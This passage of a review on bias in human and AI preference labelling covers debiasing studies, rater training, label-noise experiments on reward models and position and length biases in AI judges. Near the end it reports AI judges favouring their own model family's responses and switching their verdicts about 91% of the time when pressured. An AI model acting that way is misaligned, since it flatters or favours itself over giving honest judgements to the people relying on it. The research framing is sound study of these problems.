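These are large effects for an hour of training, and the effect on anchoring had hardly faded after 12 weeks. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so people may have done better on the later tests simply because they had seen that kind of question before. Morewedge and colleagues rotated three versions of each test, which rules out the possibility that the later questions were easier, but doesn't rule out this effect of practice.

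The game outperformed the video on confirmation bias, which is good evidence that training had an effect, since both groups took the same tests. The two formats did equally well on anchoring, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of repeating the test. The anchoring test was also the least reliable of the six.

The first game taught players to handle three kinds of confirmation-bias problem, and the tests included three more kinds that it didn't teach. On the day of training, bias fell about equally on both sets (0.78 and 0.79). Eight weeks later, the reduction was 0.24 on the taught problems and 0.65 on the others, although the difference was not significant after adjusting for players' starting scores. Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalised, but the same pattern would be expected if part of the improvement came from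 practice with the tests.

The game reduced overall bias more than the video did, but people who watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases straight after training. They scored 69 points to the game players' 59 in the first experiment, and 74 to 63 in the second. A quiz on the names and definitions of biases at the end of a vendor's course would therefore be a poor measure of whether the course had reduced labellers' bias.

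### A later decision with no reminder

Trainees who take a bias test straight after a lesson on bias know what the tester is looking for, a prompt that labellers in their third week of work don't have. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it.

They offered the first game to graduate business students in Paris. In an ordinary class, the students also did an exercise modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and looked inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in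 that day's cold. Nobody told the students that the exercise was connected to the game.

Of the 182 students who had already played the training game, 58.8% chose to race, which was the worse choice, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The difference is 13 percentage points, give or take about 11. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports in its text that trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but its online abstract gives 19%, which is the figure that follows from the two percentages.

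The students chose their own training slots, so the order of training and exercise was not random. Those who trained before the exercise also scored higher on a short reasoning test (2.44 out of 3, against 2.18). The training may have raised their scores, or sharper students may have signed up earlier. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score and for grades. They also separately analysed the 94 students who trained within three days of the exercise, before or after, since those students should be more alike. The gap was wider in this group, at 48.0% against 72.7%.

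A harder problem is that the only right answer in the exercise was to withdraw from the race, so training that merely made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that the trained students' lower confidence in their decisions did not account for the effect, but confidence in a decision is not the same as willingness to take risks. A second exercise in which racing was the right choice would have shown whether training had improved the students' judgement or only made them more cautious.

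### Fifty-four randomised trials

In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, researchers describe their much broader review. They screened 19,636 abstracts and analysed 54 randomised experiments in which almost 11,000 students learned about biases. Training worked on average, but the researchers call the effects modest. Games worked better than lectures, and courses on several biases worked better than courses on one. Confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge", but overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback.

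The finding on confirmation bias seems to contradict both studies of the detective game. One possible reason is that the 2015 experiments had no untrained group and the Paris study did not assign its untrained group at random. Well-run randomised trials may give smaller effects. The game may also be better than most courses, since it combines practice with personal feedback, which the reviewers identify as the most promising features.

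The post includes neither a pooled effect size nor a test for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. Both matter when the average trial has about 200 students, as in this review. Suppose that training has a true effect of 0.2 and that each trial compares 100 trained students with 100 untrained ones. A trial's result is then statistically significant only if the estimated effect is about 0.28 or more. If journals published only the significant results, the average published effect would be 0.37, nearly twice the true effect.

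Longer courses may achieve more. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, Bishop and colleagues (2026) followed students whose philosophy class included a semester of training in rules of good reasoning, with practice in recognising situations where people tend to misapply them. These students were less biased than students in philosophy classes without the training on every rule except the one concerning the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely). The differences were above 0.80 and lasted up to 16 months. Few vendors would pay for a semester of lessons, but labellers who stay on a project for months could practise for a few minutes each week.

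### Warning people about an anchor or asking them to argue against it

Rater-error training relies on warnings, which have a poor record against anchoring. In a classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The average estimate was 45% among those who had seen 65 and 25% among those who had seen 10. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) report in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that Wilson and colleagues (1996) tried to prevent this kind of effect by warning people about it and telling them which way it would push their estimates. Neither the warning nor a prize for the most accurate estimate reduced the effect.

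Mussweiler and his colleagues offer an explanation for why warnings fail. Someone who considers whether a car is worth 5,000 marks looks for reasons why it might be, such as its good tyres, and still has them in mind when she makes her own estimate. A warning alerts her that the estimate may be too high but doesn't give her reasons for a lower one. If they are right, prompting her to think of such reasons should help.

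Researchers tested whether listing reasons against an anchor weakens its effect on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the job. An experimenter brought them a dented ten-year-old Opel and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some of them he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and others 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Half of the participants had to list reasons against the experimenter's price before giving their own estimate, and that price influenced their estimates less. In an earlier experiment the researchers describe, on the chances of a Republican winning the next presidential election, giving a single reason against the anchor eliminated the effect.

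The experts might just have been polite, since a mechanic who thinks a car is worth far less than its owner does may not like to tell him. Asking the mechanic for reasons against the price would then let him be honest without changing what he thinks. To separate the two explanations, the researchers planned to check whether experts who listed more reasons were less influenced, which politeness alone would not predict. A labeller who disagrees with a suggestion from software presumably has less reason to be polite.

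*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a more recent, preregistered study of 1,968 people, designed partly because publication bias limits what can be learned from earlier reviews of anchoring. Debiasing reduced the effect, and incentives made little or no difference. The overall pattern fitted the theory of Mussweiler and his colleagues less well than an older one, in which people start from the anchor and adjust away from it. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the topic were less affected. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so a project probably can't solve the problem by showing a machine's suggestion on one screen and asking for the rating on the next.

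Warnings may be more useful when people supply their own anchor. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* distinguishes between anchors that people are given and anchors that they generate themselves and then deliberately adjust from. Because this adjustment takes effort, a warning or a reward might encourage people to do more of it. A labeller who gives every response a 7 unless something stands out is adjusting from her own anchor, whereas a colleague's 7 already on the form is an anchor she has been given.

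Suggestions in a labelling project are often right, so having labellers list reasons against them can introduce errors. In the earlier example, the machine was right on 90% of pairs, and labellers who caught 40% of its mistakes were wrong on 6%. Suppose each labeller first has to write down one reason why the suggested response might be the worse one. If she then catches 70% of the mistakes but also overturns 5% of the correct suggestions, her error rate rises to 7.5%.

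With three labellers per pair, however, the reasons cut the majority's error rate from 6.5% to 2.8% of pairs if the labellers decide independently. Their unnecessary objections fall on different pairs, so the other labellers usually outvote them. A project that buys one label per pair would do better not to add the reasons.

### Training raters to avoid errors or to share a standard

Personnel researchers draw a similar contrast between warning people about errors and giving them something better to do. Managers who rate employees on qualities such as preparation and courtesy make some well-known errors. A halo error occurs when a good impression of one quality influences the ratings of the others, so that all the ratings come out alike. Leniency means rating everyone too highly.

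Woehr and Huffcutt reviewed the trials in *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994). They sorted training into four types: rater-error training, training in the qualities to be rated, frame-of-reference training, and training in observing behaviour. They also separated four outcomes that researchers had often treated as interchangeable: halo, leniency, the accuracy of ratings, and the accuracy of raters' observations.

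*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, a report held by the US defence research archive, cites studies in which rater-error training reduced common rating errors, but also several that found "virtually no effect" on accuracy. Frame-of-reference training has a much better record for improving accuracy. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the 1994 review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that this training is effective at making ratings more accurate.

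*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) shows the contrast between error training and accuracy training, a close relative of frame-of-reference training, in one experiment. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to one type of training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape.

| Training | Halo | Leniency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error training | Fell | No effect | No effect |
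| Accuracy training | Not reported in the summary | Fell | Rose |
| Both | Not reported in the summary | Not reported in the summary | Lower than with accuracy training alone |

In this experiment, adding a warning about biases to a good course made people less accurate than they would have been with the course alone.

Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work either. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive it or not, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on any of the four assessment tools. But the trial was small, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has a good chance of detecting a true effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Surgeons may also already share a standard for a good knot, which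 would leave little for the training to add.

### How a rater can make fewer textbook errors and be less accurate

The usual signs of halo and leniency can be calculated without knowing how good the employee is. Ratings that are all alike suggest halo, and high ones suggest leniency. But some employees really are good at everything. Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Experts' score | Rater before training | Rater after a warning |
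|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Clarity | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Courtesy | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Before training, the rater gives three identical high marks, a pattern typical of halo and leniency errors, yet her marks differ from the experts' scores by only a third of a point on average. After the warning, her average mark falls from 6 to 4.7 and the gap between her highest and lowest marks grows from 0 to 3, so both errors seem to be gone. But her average difference from the experts has tripled to one point, because she learned what unbiased ratings are supposed to look like and changed her marks to match.

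A warning about length could do the same to preference labels. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs. An untrained labeller gets all 60 of those right and 30 of the other 40, so she picks the longer response 70 times and is right 90 times. After a warning not to reward length, she gets 45 of the 60 right and 35 of the 40. She now picks the longer response half of the time, which looks fair, but her accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80%.

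Frame-of-reference training avoids this problem because it gives raters a standard to apply instead of a list of things to avoid. Trainees therefore have no reason to vary their marks unless the performance is uneven.

### From staff appraisals to preference pairs

Frame-of-reference training teaches trainees the experts' standard, and researchers then measure the gains in accuracy against the experts' scores. This is the right test for a company that wants all its managers to apply one standard. It also works when labellers apply a developer's rules or check facts, but not when their labels are meant to record which answer people like.

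The review of the 54 trials found that students needed to see at once where they had gone wrong, but for many preference pairs nobody can tell a labeller whether her choice was wrong. Position bias is an exception, because swapping the sides shouldn't change the verdict whichever response is better. A project could give a labeller some practice pairs twice, well apart and with the sides reversed, and then show her which verdicts changed. It could also have her rate some responses with a random number already on the form, and afterwards show her how closely her scores had followed it. Both exercises would give her the personal feedback that the detective game provided, without telling her what to prefer. Nobody has yet tested them on labellers.

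The biases studied in these trials only partly match those in preference labelling. Of the six in the 2015 experiments, anchoring most clearly affects labels, but participants in anchoring trials mostly give a number, which is closer to rating a response from 1 to 10 than to choosing between two. The six do not include position bias, contrast or framing. General expertise offers little protection against framing. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reversed their choice of treatment as readily as patients when the same results appeared as death rates instead of survival rates, and another in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent as other academics across similar moral dilemmas. Frame-of-reference training might still reduce contrast, but the appraisal trials described here measured accuracy, halo and leniency, not the influence of the previous person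 rated.

Labellers also judge far more items than the people in these trials. Someone who labels 100 pairs a day, five days a week, will judge 6,000 in 12 weeks, whereas the trainees in the 2015 experiments took one follow-up test after 12 weeks. Judging thousands of pairs might reinforce good habits, or labellers might slip back into whatever is quickest. Bing's judges still drifted over the day despite their training and regular audits. A project can check for such slippage by hiding the machine's suggestion on a random share of pairs. Labellers need more training if they follow the suggestion more closely in week nine than in week two.

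Whether an hour of training is worth its cost depends mostly on how many pairs the labeller will go on to judge. At five minutes per pair, the hour costs as much as 12 labels. That adds only 0.4% to the cost of a labeller who will judge 3,000 pairs, but 40% for one who will judge 30, in which case the money might be better spent on a second labeller's judgements.

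## Experiments on reward models and model judges

The value of a remedy depends partly on how much of a labelling error reaches the trained model. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so training can average out some errors and build others into every score. The most direct way to tell these errors apart is to corrupt some labels deliberately and see how the reward model changes.

### Flipping labels at random

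Wu, whose study of secretly swapped choices appeared earlier, also trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wu switched the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

Wu tracked accuracy, which is how often the model gives the chosen response in a test pair the higher score, and the reward margin, which is how much higher that score is on average. In a curve fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halved with 16% of labels flipped, and the larger model's with 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. Flipping 30% of the labels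 therefore removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing.

Much of the lost margin is a change in scale, because random errors shrink a response's lead without reversing it. If 16% of labels flip at random, a response that would have won 95% of its comparisons wins 80.6%, and its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 2.94 to 1.42. The response is still ranked higher, so accuracy hardly changes.

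Flipping labels did more than reduce the scale of the models' scores, though. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the same model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped it ranked 20% differently. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. Noise also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. If that holds for other data, careless labelling could worsen length bias even when labellers have no preference about length.

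Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and graded the picks with the undamaged model. The gain over a random pick was 0.335 points with the original labels and fell to zero when 50% of the labels were flipped. The damaged models' own scores still rose with the number of responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. Because the undamaged model did the grading, this test can't measure harm from biases already in Anthropic's labels.

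Wu assumes that 10% to 15% of those labels were wrong to begin with, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time. That estimate looks too low, since two people who each err at random on a quarter of pairs would agree about 63% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. But if 39% of labels were wrong at random, no model could match more than about 61% of the test labels, and Wu's smaller model matched about 67%. Either the 39% estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

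### Flipping the close pairs

In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. With the small-margin flips, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the version trained without flipped labels, close to the 44% seen when half of all labels were flipped.

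Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The training formula partly supports this. Once a model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, it predicts the label with 95% confidence, and the pair hardly changes the model's weights. A pair with equal scores still produces an update at half the maximum strength. However, reversing the label on a pair with a 3-point gap should produce the strongest update of the three, so the formula doesn't explain why those reversals did so little harm. The test would be worth repeating on another dataset.

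Position bias also matters most on close pairs, but that doesn't make it as harmful as Wu's targeted test, which turned every close label around. If a project shuffles the sides, what remains is a smaller gap, which can be expressed as an equivalent rate of random flips on close pairs:

| Pull of the favoured position (b) | If sides are shuffled: same shrinkage as randomly flipping | If one style always has that position: unearned lead |
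|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.2% of labels | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 2% of labels | 0.4 |
| 2 | 29% of labels | 2 |

A position bias of b = 0.13 would explain the second response's entire lead in HelpSteer2-Preference. With a bias that small, shuffling leaves almost nothing to correct, and fitting a position term afterwards would gain very little. At b = 2, shuffling still leaves as much shrinkage as flipping labels at the rates where Wu found clear damage.

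Random flips are a reasonable stand-in for position bias only if the project has shuffled the sides. The flips are unrelated to the text, so they give the reward model no new pattern to learn. If a fixed order always favours one style, the reward model can learn to prefer that style. Wu also left the test labels intact, which made the damage easier to see than in a real project, where the test labels usually share the labellers' bias.

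### How a small lead grows

The last step of RLHF can enlarge an unearned lead in reward. Developers train the language model to get high rewards, but penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, when reward and penalty are ideally balanced, an extra lead of d multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(d/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

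In the earlier example of careless labellers who clicked left, bulleted responses gained an unearned lead of 0.20. With λ = 0.1, that lead would multiply their odds by 7.4. A model that initially used bullets in half of its answers would then use them in 88%, if nothing else separated the two styles. Real training doesn't reach the ideal balance exactly, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the actual increase has to be measured.

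Some evidence suggests that trained models exaggerate biases tied to content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases in reward models and model judges to their training data. Across the biases tested, the model's preference conflicted with most people's in 39.4% of evaluations.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Another approach keeps all the labels but makes some of them count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor β:

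P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (score of A − score of B))

Developers usually fix β at one value for the whole dataset. Horter and colleagues calculate it separately for each label:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely it is that the labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias. β falls to one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how abruptly it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, β is 0.95 for a label with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5.

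Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer, and D is 0.5 for each of the three and 0.3 for the one. If β is 1 for all four labels, the reward model learns to score the biased answer 1.1 points higher. With separate values of β, it learns to score the correct answer about 2.6 points higher.

The biased labels in the experiments came from a simulation, not from people. Horter and colleagues took questions that psychologists and AI researchers had designed to provoke known biases. One is the Linda problem, where most people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. For each question, the training data contained three labels preferring the biased answer and one preferring the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. On the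 larger dataset, with about 29,000 cases, the results were:

| Language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| After training with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| After training with β set for each label | 67.6% |

Setting β at random did no better than fixing it, so the gain came from which labels were given less weight. The gain also depended on the judge assessing the labeller's answer. On the smaller dataset, when the judge assessed only whether the question invited bias, 9.4% of the model's answers were correct, about the same as with a fixed β. Judging the question alone can't distinguish a labeller who fell for the Linda problem from one who solved it.

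The method depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the gain over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to check whether the judge's scores were inverted, and reversed them if so. They chose k and θ on questions with known answers too.

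With this help, the judge identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with the simpler option of discarding the labels and training on the judge's own picks. Those picks would have been right more often than the trained model was. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's knowledge can override bad labels, but it does not show that the labels improved the result. Matters of taste have no known answers on which to tune the judge, and the researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated preferences.

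### Weights compared with a position term

Lowering β is the wrong correction for position bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but A always comes first and wins 60% of the time because b = 0.4. If an analyst sets β to 0.5 for all of these labels, the reward model has to score A 0.8 higher to fit the same win rate, which doubles the error from 0.4 to 0.8. A position term subtracts the 0.4 and gives the two responses equal scores, but estimating it requires some pairs in the other order.

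A position term needs a record of which response came first but no judge, whereas the weighting method relies on a judge to recognise a biased choice from the text. The text doesn't show whether position decided a label, so weighting is better suited to errors like the one in the Linda problem, which favour the same answer in either order.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a fitted position term. Its reward models learn from the full rating scale, from "much worse" to "much better", by fitting thresholds between adjacent ratings. One version forces the thresholds to be symmetric around zero. The other drops this constraint, so its thresholds could absorb a bias towards the first or second response if the dataset lists the responses in the order labellers saw them.

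The symmetric version did better than the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, three base models and the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data. This fits with the small position gaps in those datasets, which left little for the extra thresholds to correct. But the asymmetric version could also have done worse because it has six free thresholds to estimate instead of three. A single position term would be a fairer test.

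Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method withstands "systematic shift noise", in which each affected label moves one step up or down the scale with equal probability. With every label shifted, the average benchmark score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Because these shifts have no overall direction, the test doesn't show what would happen if labellers consistently leaned one way.

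### AI judges and the order of responses

Many projects now use a language model instead of people as the judge, which makes it cheap to judge every pair in both orders. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI preferences, did this and averaged the results. The largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

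Later judges have the same problem to very different degrees. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had 12 models judge 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They then swapped the responses and asked again. Here are five of the judges and the average for all 12:

| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | Chose first position both times | Chose second position both times |
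|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

In the remaining 16% of cases, the verdict changed in some other way, for example from a win to a tie. Qwen3-32B favoured neither position overall, yet almost a third of its verdicts changed, so a judge can split evenly between positions and still be unreliable. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more stable.

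In PRIMEAPE, human annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. The A responses may have been better, or the annotators may have favoured the first position. If so, a model judge with the same position bias would appear more accurate than it is.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analyses 27,734 comparisons with randomised positions. People chose the second response almost exactly half of the time, but all three model judges leaned towards it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response about 60% of the time. The tasks were different, but a developer shouldn't assume that a correction fitted to one version of a judge will suit the next.

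The order of responses can also distort tests of a judge. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model's agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response people preferred came second instead of first. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), swapping the order changed one judge's accuracy by 46.2 points. The researchers' own judge, which they trained with randomised order, gave much more stable results, although other parts of its training may have contributed.

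### What running both orders achieves

Using both orders protects averages well from position bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines whether model judges favour text written by the same model. Across 27 runs, position decided a median of 40% of items, and it could greatly change a single result. But the average preference for a judge's own text was −0.026 with all items and −0.025 without those that position had decided. Position bias had almost no effect on the average because it was equally common whether or not the judge was reading its own model's text.

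Position bias is harder to correct in individual pairs. Yin and colleagues tested three small models on choices between résumés and between paint colours, at different temperatures (a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output). At a temperature of zero, where there is almost no chance involved, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour comparison. Averaging the two orders then gives 50–50, as if the model had no preference.

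At a temperature of 1, however, 8 of the 12 colour comparisons showed a statistically significant preference. Yin and colleagues explain this with an example in which A is worth 5.0, B is worth 5.1 and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first always wins, so averaging over both orders hides B's small advantage. If the first option's value varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 87.5% of the time when first and 37.5% when second, or 62.5% overall.

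A developer who uses an AI judge may need to ask it about each pair several times in each order, at a higher temperature. Human choices already vary, which is why, under the Bradley–Terry formula, human labels collected in shuffled order still show which option people prefer. The results come from older models and from pairs that the researchers selected because neither option won consistently, so the problem is probably rarer in ordinary data.

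Removing an order effect doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that pick a score from a list and varied the order of the scores. Averaging over several orders brought only the judges that had been strongly biased closer to human ratings.

### Errors that AI judges share

Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove biases about their content, and model judges have many such biases. In PRIMEAPE, model judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, this difference was 9.1 percentage points for overall quality. Judges also favoured responses from their own model family by 5 to 11 points in nine of the 12 combinations that Mikhailov and colleagues tested.

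Adding more judges did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the human label, another of the five also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9 on the benchmark's main measure, slightly below the best single judge at 49.4.

Model judges are also easy to sway. Wu told models which response they had chosen, then said the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. A project that shows an AI judge someone else's verdict could therefore have more anchoring than it had with human labellers.

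### A comparison still to be made

Searches of preprints found no study that trained one reward model on human labels collected in a shuffled order and another on labels collected in a fixed order. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled tweets and showed that the design of the labelling form can affect a model, but they didn't compare a shuffled order with a fixed one.

A researcher could make the comparison without new labels by using a large existing dataset in which the order of the responses was randomised and recorded. They would train one reward model only on pairs in which the more heavily formatted response came first, a second only on pairs in which it came second, and a third on a random mixture of the same size. If the first position has a pull of 0.13, the first two models should differ by about 0.26 in how strongly they favour formatting on close pairs, and the third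 should fall roughly halfway between them. About 900 labels per group would usually be enough to detect the difference in the labels themselves, but training the reward models would take many more.
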